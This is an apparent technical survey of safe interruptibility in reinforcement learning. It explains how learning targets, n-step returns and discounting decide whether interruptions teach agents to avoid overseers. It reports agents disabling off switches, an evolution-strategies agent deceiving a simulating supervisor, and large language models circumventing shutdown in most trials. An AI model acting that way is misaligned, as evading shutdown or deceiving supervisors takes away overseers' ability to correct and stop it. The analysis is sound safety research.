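Safe Sarsa avoids this by drawing an action from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer took a different one. The draw reflects any exploration in that policy, so an agent that tries "wait" on one in twenty visits to X gets a value of 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55 for "short". The missing 0.45 is due to the agent's own exploration and would be the same without an overseer.

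Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that Sarsa isn't. In their proof, Sarsa's estimates settle on values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γE[θI(s′)Q(s′, aᴵᴺᵀ) + (1 − θI(s′)) max Q(s′, b)]

where aᴵᴺᵀ is the action that the interruption policy picks. Because θ appears in the equation, the result depends on how often the overseer intervenes. The equations for the other two rules don't contain it.

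El Mhamdi and colleagues turn this into a general test. They call a learning rule neutral if the update doesn't depend on θ and neither do the contents of each record, once the state, the executed action and the current values are known. Q-learning passes because its record contains only a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Sarsa's record also contains the next action, which the overseer may have chosen, so Sarsa fails.

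The choice of target can't repair a log of proposed actions, which leads all three rules to value "short" at 4.5.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The proofs assume bounded rewards and a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Learning rates must shrink fast enough for random noise to average out, but slowly enough for later experience to correct early mistakes. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, even as its policy settles on the actions it ranks highest.

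The last condition is why Orseau and Armstrong let the agent ignore some interruptions, and it limits how fast compliance can rise. In one of their schedules, with its constants set to 1, an agent on its nth visit to a state explores with probability 1/√n and complies with an interruption with probability 1 − 1/√n. The chance that it explores and is free to do so is then

1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n

The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the agent will keep trying every action. If compliance rose faster, as 1 − 1/n, the chance of an attempt would be 1/n^1.5. Those terms add up to only about 2.6, so the attempts would eventually stop for good.

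The guarantee therefore takes effect very slowly. After 10,000 visits to a state, the agent can expect to make fewer than one free exploratory move there over the next 10,000. Under a second schedule, which sets compliance at 1 − 1/log t for all states at once, the agent would still disregard about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that compliance could rise faster in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster it could rise without losing the guarantee.

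If the overseer always blocks an action, no target will help, because the action's value never changes from its initial value. If "forward" starts at 0, all three rules value "short" at 0 instead of the correct 9, and the agent takes the detour as though it had learned to avoid the overseer. If "forward" starts at 20, Q-learning and Safe Sarsa value "short" at 18, and the agent keeps entering the corridor, where the overseer stops it. Sarsa still values "short" at 0, because its target uses the executed "wait". In the environments that Chen's test covers, a blocking rule preserves the best policy if and only if the agent can still try every action in every state by some route.

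### Overseers who respond to the whole policy

Orseau and Armstrong's main results concern an overseer who reacts to the agent's current state. Langlois and Everitt's model also covers an overseer who examines the policy itself, because the probability of executing an action, P(a | π, s), can depend on what the policy would do in other states. They call π the virtual policy and use "empirical policy" for the actions that actually result.

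In an ordinary task, there are several equivalent ways to define the best policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these come apart once someone modifies the agent's actions. They compare four objectives:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest total reward in the world as it is, overseer included. Evolution strategies work this way. They try out variations of a policy and favour those that score well, without estimating the value of any single action.
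- Bellman optimality requires Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[max Q(s′, b)]. Q-learning aims for this.
- Virtual policy value replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ comes from π. The corresponding algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, extends Safe Sarsa to overseers who respond to the policy.
- Empirical policy value also uses Q(s′, a′), but a′ comes from P, so it is the action that was executed. This is ordinary Sarsa, which they call Empirical Sarsa.

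The objectives differ in which of the two ways of avoiding an overseer they reward.

| Objective | Rewards steering away from oversight | Rewards adapting the policy to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Yes | No |

P doesn't appear in the equations for Bellman optimality or virtual policy value. Whatever the overseer does, their solutions are the best policies for a world where the agent's choices are always carried out. The equation for empirical policy value includes P for the next step and all later ones, but it takes the current action as given. An agent that follows it will avoid states where it expects interventions, but once in such a state, it will choose as though nobody were going to intervene.

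That inconsistency can prevent Empirical Sarsa from settling on any policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 pays 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The overseer replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. Otherwise, action 3 is worth more than 2, so the agent should always choose it. But if it does, the overseer replaces the action, the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent should choose action 1.

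An agent's objective is a better predictor of how it responds to oversight than whether its algorithm is on-policy or off-policy, the distinction Leike and colleagues used to explain the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. For methods like these, the objective depends on whose action the target uses for the next state. Langlois and Everitt class Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it evaluates the agent's current policy, yet it converges to the same values as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa is arguably off-policy here, since it leaves out the overseer's share of the behaviour, but evolution strategies and Empirical Sarsa are both on-policy by any reading and still respond to oversight differently.

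### An overseer who runs a simulation first

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in their Simulation-Oversight environment. A supervisor first simulates the policy, then aborts the real attempt if the simulated agent cheats. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task honestly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort. The reward for completing the task honestly is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and the reward for aborting is −3.

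They trained each of four algorithms 100 times, for ten million steps per run. All 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The averages in the last column follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other setting.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
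| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and worked honestly in both settings would average 1.8. The Q-learning and Sarsa agents started out choosing reality and working honestly there because of how the program broke ties between equal values, and training made them worse. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned that exploiting the flaw in reality yields 3 when the supervisor allows it. This happened occasionally because the agents kept exploring and the supervisor let about one in fifteen real attempts proceed, but their targets did not account for how rarely it happened. Empirical Sarsa included the forced aborts in its value for reality, so it stayed in simulation. Evolution strategies needed far more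 training data but found a policy that deceives the supervisor.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. I think this is right about detection, but it depends on the supervisor investigating the repeated aborts. Without the check, the Q-learning agent would actually exploit the flaw, just as the deceptive one does.

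### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt then ran the same four algorithms 15 times each on two grids adapted from Leike and colleagues. Off-Switch is the warehouse corridor where one cell halts the agent half the time unless it has pressed the button. In the original version, an interrupted agent is stuck in that cell for the rest of the episode, so whether an agent there can move depends on what happened earlier. Langlois and Everitt added a cell beside the corridor to hold interrupted agents, so the agent's position always shows whether it has been interrupted.

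In the original Whisky-Gold, the bottle lies on the direct path to the goal, and drinking from it earns 5 points, while reaching the goal earns 50. Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid from six by three cells to four by two. Random moves do less harm on such a small grid, so they biased the moves away from the goal. After a drink, a random move replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time, and four out of five of these moves go down or left.

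Like Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. No algorithm did what its designers would want in both grids.

The evidence for Virtual Sarsa is a little weaker than for the others. Towards the end of training on Off-Switch, its average probability of disabling the switch rose, and individual runs went back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the cause was probably their fixed learning rate, which they used because learning with the shrinking rate their theory calls for was extremely slow on this grid.

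The trade-off arises because a target does not distinguish an overseer's intervention from a fault in the agent. Suppose nobody is watching the corridor, but the robot has a bad wheel that jams in X half the time and ends the episode. The records could be identical to those of the overseer's stops, and Q-learning would again value "short" at 9. This time 9 is wrong, because the wheel will keep jamming after training, so the robot should take the detour. A designer who knows which kind of replacement to expect can treat the two differently in the log, but using one target for the whole run means ignoring both or planning around both.

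### Flawed rewards, finite training and neural networks

One objection is that Orseau and Armstrong's theorems assume the designers have already written the correct reward function, which is the hard part. If the reward is wrong, an intervention may be the only sign of the problem, and a target that ignores interventions discards that sign. In Simulation-Oversight, Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor stopped it nearly every time. When a stop is meant to teach the agent, Sarsa's value of 4.5 may be closer to what the overseer wants.

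The theorems also describe only behaviour in the limit, whereas real training runs are finite, and they don't cover every kind of algorithm. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, which raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. Their test had three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and a rule that tended to execute the action the policy made least likely. Over 100 runs, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action but averaged −0.46 because the rule reversed their preferences. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE fit neither pattern, splitting its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaging −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation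 to future work.

The most serious gap is that the proofs cover tables, which store a separate number for every state and action, but not neural networks. A network uses shared parameters, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that updates to a table don't require a particular distribution of states for stability, but that this advantage disappears with function approximation, which replaces the table with a network or another formula. Interruptions could therefore alter a network's values even if they don't affect the target, because they change how often the agent reaches each state and completes each action.

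For example, the corridor agent's network might be unable to distinguish X from a similar-looking state Y, where the reward for "forward" is only 5. The network would then have to give "forward" the same value in both states. If the agent makes two trips through X for every trip through Y, the value that best fits its records is the average of 10, 10 and 5, or about 8.3. "Short" is then worth 7.5, so the agent prefers it to the detour, which is worth 7.2. If the overseer stops half the trips through X, the log of executed actions contains one "forward" from X for every one from Y. The average falls to 7.5 and the value of "short" falls to 6.75, so the agent takes the detour, even though it is using Q-learning and the log is correct.

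Reweighting the records to restore the original proportions would fix this example. Larger problems are harder because Q-learning with a network may not settle on any values. It combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, and this combination, known as the deadly triad, can make estimates diverge. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that this happens because bootstrapping methods usually don't minimise any fixed objective. Temporal-difference learning is guaranteed to converge when it uses a linear approximation and data from the policy it is evaluating. Safe Sarsa loses this guarantee under interruptions because some of its data comes from the overseer's choices.

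To keep training stable, DQN, the standard neural version of Q-learning, learns from a store of old records and computes its targets with a copy of the network that changes only occasionally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both techniques as practical aids without a mathematical guarantee. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), theorists still don't fully understand Q-learning with function approximation, which can be unstable even in the linear case. One linear variant, which uses a separate target network and truncation, is provably stable but still has some approximation error.

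The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. When Leike and colleagues trained small networks on the original Whisky-Gold grid, an agent with a Q-learning target drank the whisky, while the same agent with a Sarsa target avoided it. Since only the update rule differed, the result is good evidence that the target still matters in a network. However, the experiment used only one small grid, with the whisky in place of a human overseer.

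Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen large language models worked through maths problems and learned partway that their next request would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. The experiment didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show whether a different value target would have changed the result.

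The choice of target bears on a theoretical argument that competent agents will resist being switched off. Thorstad sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will prevent the pressing. The theorem assumes that the agent plans backwards from its predictions of what will follow each choice, including the chance of a shutdown. Q-learning on a log of executed actions doesn't satisfy that assumption, because its values leave out the chance of an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong consider an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. No real computer could run it, but they prove that a version of it meets the weaker definition of safe interruptibility,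 so great ability doesn't by itself imply resistance to being stopped.

### Selecting among trained agents

Developers often train several agents and keep the ones that earn the most reward. This selection can undo the effect of a good target, even if the learning rule stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that it can bring back an incentive that the learning rule had hidden. In one test, an agent played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating would help it in the next round, but the designers had set it to consider only the current reward, so it was supposed to defect.

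Ordinary learning algorithms generally behaved as intended, although Q-learning sometimes failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This could make the failure rate high. Each agent still learned from immediate rewards, but the selection step compared results over longer periods and favoured agents that had cooperated.

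The same thing could happen in the corridor. An agent with the correct value of 9 takes the short route and, because of the stops, averages a reward of 5 per episode. An agent that prefers the detour collects 8. A developer who ranks them by reward will keep the second agent, even though neither agent's learning rule penalised the stops. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, the selection step maximises reward, which favours both avoiding oversight and learning to pass it. The developer could avoid this by ranking the agents on episodes without an overseer, where the short route earns 10 and the detour still earns 8.

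## Setting n-step returns and eligibility traces

One-step Q-learning is slow when rewards are rare. If a task takes fifty steps and gives a reward only at the end, the first success raises the estimated value of only the last decision, and the change then spreads back one decision at a time. Many practical systems therefore build each target from several observed rewards plus an estimate of the rest. This speeds up learning, but if an overseer intervenes during those steps, the targets for the agent's earlier decisions include rewards that depend on what the overseer did.

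### Targets with several observed rewards

An n-step return adds up n observed rewards and then bootstraps. With Q-learning's maximum at the end, it is

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, b)

Setting n to 1 gives the usual Q-learning target. If the episode ends within n steps, the return consists entirely of observed rewards.

A designer who doesn't want to commit to one n can average over all of them. In the λ-return, each extra step gets λ times the weight of the one before:

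Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ)(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

The target is the one-step target when λ is 0 and the complete observed return when λ is 1. Raising λ makes the target less dependent on faulty estimates but more variable, because randomness accumulates over a longer run of rewards. Intermediate values usually work best in practice, according to *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016). In the 1990s, Peng and Williams combined λ-returns with Q-learning's maximum in a method now called Peng's Q(λ).

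### One stop, several updates

An algorithm can get roughly the same effect during an episode by keeping an eligibility trace for each state and action, a number that fades as the agent's last visit recedes. At every step, the algorithm

1. computes the temporal-difference error,
2. multiplies every trace by γλ,
3. adds 1 to the trace of the current state and action, and
4. moves every value by the learning rate times the error times that value's trace.

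In the backward view of eligibility traces, the agent uses each error to update its value estimates for earlier decisions. In Peng's Q(λ), the error used for those earlier decisions is r + γ max Q(s′, b) − max Q(s, b). It compares the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in s′ with the value the agent had estimated for the best action in s.

Suppose the corridor is longer, so that the agent makes three moves to reach X, and the correct values of those moves are 7.29, 8.1 and 9. Let λ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.1. The overseer now replaces "forward" with "wait". The best action in X was worth 10 and the agent got 0, so the error is −10. The traces of the three moves, starting with the most recent, are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.53. Their values fall from 9 to 8.19, from 8.1 to 7.44 and from 7.29 to 6.76. One-step Q-learning would not have changed any of these three values.

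The value of "forward", the action that the overseer blocked, stays at 10 because the log shows that the agent executed "wait". The blame for the stop goes instead to the moves that brought the agent to X.

### How much leaks in the corridor

In the original corridor, with executed actions in the log, the one-step return for "short" is 9 on every trip. The two-step return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the agent gets through and 0 if the overseer stops it, for an average of 4.5. The episode is over by then, so all longer returns are the same as the two-step one. The λ-return gives the first a weight of 1 − λ and the others a combined weight of λ, so the average target is

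(1 − λ) × 9 + λ × 4.5 = 9 − 4.5λ

"Detour" is worth 7.2 for every λ, because nobody intervenes in D. Once λ exceeds 0.4, the short route is worth less than that, so the agent switches to the detour. At a common setting of λ = 0.9, the short route is worth only 4.95. A plain two-step return values it at 4.5, the same as Sarsa. Q-learning's maximum doesn't help here, because the episode ends before the algorithm can use it.

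If the overseer stops the agent with probability p, the average target is 9 − 9pλ, and the preference flips when pλ exceeds 0.2. With λ at 0.9, stopping 23% of trips is enough. With λ at 0.2 or less, no stopping rate flips the preference, although stopping the agent still lowers the value.

A fixed n can also give contradictory values to moves on the same path. In the longer corridor with n at 2, the value of the last move before X falls from 9 to 4.5. The move before it keeps its correct value of 8.1, because its two-step return ends at X and bootstraps from X's value of 10. The first move bootstraps from the value of the last move, so its own value falls from 7.29 to about 3.6.

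The formula for the corridor is a special case of a theorem in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021). Let μ be the behaviour policy, which gives the probability of each executed action, with the overseer's interventions included. If μ stays fixed, Peng's Q(λ) converges to the values of the best policy that follows μ with probability λ and chooses freely the rest of the time, so λ is in effect the share of the overseer's behaviour that the agent treats as its own. In X, μ goes forward half the time, so this mixture goes forward with probability 1 − λ/2, and "short" is worth 9 × (1 − λ/2), or 9 − 4.5λ.

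Kozuno and colleagues also prove that Peng's Q(λ) finds the best policy if the behaviour policy slowly tracks the one that always takes the highest-valued action. Ordinary training often comes close to meeting this condition, since the agent acts on its own values and explores less over time. This helps explain why uncorrected returns do well in practice despite their weak guarantees. But an overseer who keeps stopping half the attempts in X prevents the two policies from matching there, so the theorem doesn't apply to neutral interventions that continue throughout training.

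### Cutting and reweighting the return

Several older algorithms correct for the difference between the behaviour policy and the target policy π, the one whose values the agent is meant to learn. Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, write these corrections in a common form. The update to an earlier decision is proportional to

δ₀ + γc₁δ₁ + γ²c₁c₂δ₂ + …

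where each error δ compares the reward and the next state's value under π with the value of the executed action. The coefficient c depends on that action. If c is 0 at some step, nothing from that step onwards reaches the earlier decision, which is known as cutting the trace.

In the corridor, π always chooses "forward" in X, while μ gives "forward" and "wait" a probability of ½ each. With correct values in X, the methods produce these targets for "short":

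| Method | Coefficient c | Target after a completed trip | Target after a stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's Q(λ) | No correction | 9 | 9 × (1 − λ) | 9 − 4.5λ |
| Watkins's Q(λ) | λ for the highest-valued action, 0 for others | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Full importance weighting | π/μ | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Tree backup | λπ | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Retrace | λ × min(1, π/μ) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Watkins's Q(λ) cuts the trace at "wait", because "wait" isn't the best action, and uses the one-step target instead. Tree backup and Retrace do the same here, since π never chooses "wait". The row for importance weighting is for the plain form described earlier, which reweights uninterrupted episodes and uses rewards without value estimates.

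All four repairs need the executed action. If the log stores the proposed action instead, every record from X shows "forward", so no trace is cut and "short" falls to 4.5. Importance weighting does no better, because the two policies look identical in the log.

Harutyunyan and colleagues study another option, which leaves the trace uncut at c = λ and relies on the error δ instead. After a stop, δ compares a reward of 0 with the value of "wait", which is also 0. The error is therefore 0, and "short" keeps its value of 9. This works only once the agent has learned the value of "wait". If that value starts at 5, stops will still lower the value of "short" for a while.

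Their convergence guarantee for learning the best policy also requires λ to be below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is only 0.056 when γ is 0.9. The corridor doesn't need this guarantee because the values in X depend only on immediate rewards. For a fixed target policy, the limit on λ depends on how far the executed behaviour departs from that policy. If the overseer replaces the policy's action with probability p, the guarantee holds for any λ up to 1 as long as p is below about 5.5% at γ = 0.9, or 0.5% at γ = 0.99. The method therefore suits an overseer who rarely intervenes.

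### Which methods need the intervention probability

Watkins's Q(λ) and tree backup need only the target policy. Importance weighting and Retrace also need the behavior policy μ, which depends on how likely the overseer was to intervene. Human overseers rarely know that probability. Munos and colleagues suggest estimating μ from the data when it is unknown.

Many training programs already store the agent's own action probabilities, so a programmer could easily use them in place of μ by mistake. Suppose the agent explores by proposing "wait" on 5% of its visits to X, and π includes that exploration. "Short" should then be worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. With the overseer, "wait" happens 52.5% of the time, so its correct ratio is 0.05/0.525, or about 0.095. If the program divides by the agent's own probabilities instead, the ratio is 1 for every action. Plain importance weighting then gives "short"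 a value of about 4.3, and Retrace no longer cuts any traces.

A simpler remedy, which doesn't require estimating the overseer's habits, is to record who was in control and cut the trace at every step where the human acted. In this example, about 9.5% of the "wait" records come from the agent, so the average coefficient for "wait" is 0.095λ, the same as Retrace would use. The remedy follows from the condition that Munos and colleagues prove sufficient for a fixed target policy, which is that c lies between 0 and π/μ. The remedy also assumes that the agent's policy hasn't changed since it collected the data, so old records need a further correction for the agent's earlier behaviour.

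### What the repairs cost

Cutting sacrifices some of the speed that made multi-step returns attractive. Munos and colleagues give a bound on how much error remains after each full round of updates, and it depends on how long the traces survive. Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 1, the agent otherwise follows its target policy, and the human acts on a random share of steps. The number of rounds that guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error is then:

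| Share of steps under human control | Error remaining after one round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 47% | 7 |
| 50% | 82% | 23 |
| One-step learning, any share | 90% | 44 |

Even when a human is in control half the time, cutting needs only about half as many rounds as one-step learning. These figures are for exact updates, which average over all possible outcomes. With sampled data, longer returns are also noisier.

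Importance weighting keeps the full return but can make it extremely noisy. A trip that passes ten points like X without a stop gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and only one trip in 1,024 does this. In a task of unlimited length with a reward at every step, the variance becomes infinite once the overseer replaces at least 1 − γ² of the agent's actions, or 19% at γ = 0.9. Retrace avoids this by capping each ratio at 1.

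Munos and colleagues compared the methods on 60 Atari games, where the mismatch came from old records rather than a human. Retrace and tree backup did far better than one-step Q-learning early in training. Retrace was the best method on 30 games and tree backup on 15. But Kozuno and colleagues found that on simulated control tasks, uncorrected returns often beat the methods that cut traces. A designer who chooses an algorithm by such benchmarks may therefore pick one that leaks, because the leak doesn't show up in benchmarks without an overseer.

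Kozuno and colleagues also list a compromise, α-trace, whose target is the value of a policy that mixes π with the behaviour policy. If π's share of the mixture is α, the corridor's short route is worth 4.5 + 4.5α, so the agent prefers the detour when α is below 0.6. A variant called C-trace adjusts α to keep the traces near a chosen length. More frequent interventions would shorten the traces, so C-trace would lower α, and the agent would take more account of the overseer.

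### What the off-switch experiment can show

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each on the off-switch gridworld. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts action probabilities with the help of a critic, learned from five-step segments and pressed the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, ignored the interruptions. Because the agents used different learning algorithms, the comparison does not isolate the effect of multi-step returns.

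But Leike and colleagues modified the Rainbow agent. Rainbow normally includes n-step returns, and they set n to 1 to "avoid partial on-policy behavior". They also had to change the program so that it learned from the executed action. They mention that an agent with n set to 3 quickly learns to avoid the whisky in their other grid, but they give no figures and report no such run with the off switch.

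The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of multi-step returns from the other differences between A2C and Rainbow. A2C would probably have pressed the button with one-step targets too. Its critic estimates the average outcome of being in the interruption cell, including the times when the agent gets stuck there, so even a one-step target would include the overseer's effect.

Setting n to 3 might not have changed Rainbow's choice on this grid either. A halted agent there loses 1 point per step rather than everything at once. The three-step return for moving into the interruption cell would count two wasted steps and then bootstrap from the same cell, as though the agent were free to leave. Ignoring discounting, this lowers the return by 2 points on half the trips, or 1 point on average, while taking the route past the button appears to lower it by about 4. In the whisky grid, the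 random moves continue after the bootstrapped state, so every three-step return includes new losses, which may be why n mattered there.

The claim that λ-returns make Q-learning leak rests on the derivation and the theorem of Kozuno and colleagues, not on an experiment with an overseer. A direct test would train the same agent on the same task with several values of n or λ, with and without trace cutting, and compare its choices with those of an uninterrupted agent.

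### Action chunks in robot training

Recent work on training robots with human help often uses action chunks, short sequences of actions that the policy chooses together. *SEAR* (2026), a chunking method, notes that the basic difficulty with n-step returns from stored data is that the actions and rewards come from a different distribution than the current policy would produce. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) avoids this by giving the critic the whole chunk. An n-step return is then an unbiased target for that chunk, as long as the value estimate at the end of the chunk is unbiased. The same return is generally biased for a critic that scores single actions.

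In the corridor, a critic for two-action chunks would learn that "short, forward" is worth 9 and "short, wait" is worth 0. The stop no longer lowers the value of "short" in general, because the critic evaluates "short" and "wait" together. The agent compares 9 with 7.2 for "detour, forward" and takes the short route.

*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated robot that fits windows into a wall with 2 mm of clearance on each side. Each chunk lasts ten steps, or one second. If a human takes over partway through, the log keeps the actions actually carried out, and the critic learns the value of that mixed chunk without reweighting the human's steps. With 12 to 15 minutes of human control during three hours of training, the robot eventually placed every window by itself. Jin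 and colleagues tested different chunk lengths only in a version without interventions, so their results don't show how chunk length and takeovers interact.

The proof for chunks assumes that the policy chooses all the actions at the start, but a human reacts to what happens during the chunk. Suppose the corridor has a door in X that is open half the time, and a human who has taken over goes forward only when it is open. Every logged "short, forward" chunk then ends with a reward of 10, and the critic values it at 9. An agent that commits to both actions in advance would run into the closed door half the time and average 4.5. This problem is probably smaller with one-second chunks than with longer ones, but recording the executed actions doesn't remove it.

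Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, deliberately include human interventions in the return. Their critic also scores chunks, but its target is the full observed return to the end of the episode, equivalent to setting λ to 1. They want successful human corrections to raise the value of the states and actions that led to them, and they don't label which steps the human controlled. The policy imitates either its own action or a logged one, whichever the critic scores higher.

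On a real USB-insertion task, this approach reached 99% success in 30 minutes, compared with about five hours for HIL-SERL, an established method that bootstraps from the current policy's actions. However, the two methods also train the policy differently, and Wang and Wang have only planned the experiment that would isolate the critic's effect. Success rates also don't show whether the robot learned to avoid or provoke human interventions.

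Full returns can wrongly lower or raise the value of earlier actions. A maintenance stop lowers the value of every chunk before it, and a rescue gives credit to the mistake that prompted it. Imitating the human's recovery should reduce the second problem as training goes on, and the 99% success rate in tests without human help suggests that it did on this task.

Other systems handle the boundary differently. *BEE* (2026) puts all executed actions into the critic's data, copies the corrected chunks into a second store, and uses the corrections to limit how far the policy can depart from what a human would do. *UniIntervene++* trains a scheduler that decides whether the robot's policy or an automatic helper acts next. The scheduler adds up rewards over several steps, but a human takeover ends the current period of control, so the sum stops there and the algorithm bootstraps. This has much the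 same effect as cutting the trace, although its purpose is to compare controllers that run for different lengths of time. *UniIntervene++* trains the robot's own policy with HIL-SERL's update, unchanged.

### When the intervention is a lesson

Unless the log records the reason for each stop, cutting traces removes the intended effect of instructive stops on learning along with the unwanted effect of neutral ones. In the earlier example of five stops in ten trips, two were neutral and three were instructive. If the algorithm cuts the trace only at the two neutral stops, the average target for "short" is 9 − 2.7λ. The agent then takes the detour only if λ is above two-thirds, because at lower values the instructive stops don't reduce the target enough to change its choice.

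How much credit a trace gives a mistake also depends on how quickly the human reacts. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. The timing of more than half of the interventions varied by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and γλ is 0.81, a mistake three steps before the intervention still gets 53% of the full update. A mistake 33 steps before it gets about 0.1%, and most of the blame goes to the harmless moves just before the intervention.

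## Setting the discount factor and the horizon of human feedback

The lower the discount factor γ, the less a stop affects the decisions before it. A penalty that comes ten steps after a decision has a weight of γ¹⁰, which is 0.35 when γ is 0.9, 0.90 when γ is 0.99, and 0.99 when γ is 0.999. After a hundred steps, the weights are 0.00003, 0.37 and 0.90.

Discounting applies per step, so the effect of a given γ over real time depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* mentions a prosthesis controller with a seemingly far-sighted γ of 0.99. Its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead had a weight of only 0.13.

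### What a lower γ does to the leak

In the corridor, a lower γ doesn't help. If the algorithm counts the stops, "short" is worth γ × (½ × 10) = 5γ and "detour" is worth 8γ. Both routes take the same number of steps, so γ cancels and the agent takes the detour whether γ is 0.99 or 0.1. For the same reason, the agent switches routes at a stopping rate of 20% for any γ above 0. When γ is 0, both routes are worth 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

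A lower γ can even make the leak worse. Suppose the overseer holds the agent in X for ten steps and then lets it continue to the goal, so the stop only delays the reward. With γ at 0.99, "short" is worth 0.99 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 9.04) = 9.4 and "detour" is worth 7.9, so the agent keeps to the short route. With γ at 0.9, the delayed reward shrinks from 9.04 to 3.5, "short" falls to 6.1, and "detour" is better at 7.2. The agent switches to the detour when γ is below about 0.95.

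Lowering γ helps when avoiding the overseer reduces reward immediately and increases it only much later. Suppose disabling an off switch loses the agent 1 point now and saves it an expected 5 points twenty steps later. With γ at 0.99, the discounted saving is 4.1 points, so the agent disables the switch. With γ at 0.9, the discounted saving is 0.6 points, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

The drawback is that the agent becomes equally short-sighted about its task, because discounting depends on when a consequence arrives and not on whether a human caused it. If the agent could give up 1 point to charge its battery and earn 5 more points twenty steps later, the numbers would be the same, and it would let the battery run down.

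### Feedback as a judgement on recent actions

A human watching an agent can also tell it directly how well it is doing, for example by pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. This feedback doesn't need the same horizon as the task's reward, because the human may already have thought about the consequences. Someone who praises the agent for turning towards the goal is responding to where the turn will lead.

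TAMER, a training framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats each human signal as a judgement on what the agent has just done. It learns a function that predicts the human's feedback for each state and action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, since the agent never adds up feedback over future steps.

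People take time to react, so TAMER divides each signal among recent actions according to an estimate of how long the human took to respond. In one experiment, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds was equally likely, while each of the agent's steps lasted about 0.8 seconds. If a trainer pressed a key 0.2 seconds into a step, 80% of the period they could have been reacting to would fall in the previous step, so that step's action would get 80% of the credit. If the key press came 0.6 seconds into the step, the current action would get all of it.

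Such a narrow window may not suit interventions that take longer to decide on. In *GAINS*, the timing of the operators' takeovers often varied by more than the width of the window.

In the corridor, a TAMER agent whose trainer praises "short" will keep choosing it however often the overseer stops it in X, because the lost reward of 10 isn't part of the feedback. If the trainer also presses the criticism key at each stop, the delay window determines whether the criticism is assigned to "forward" or to "short", which can itself produce a leak.

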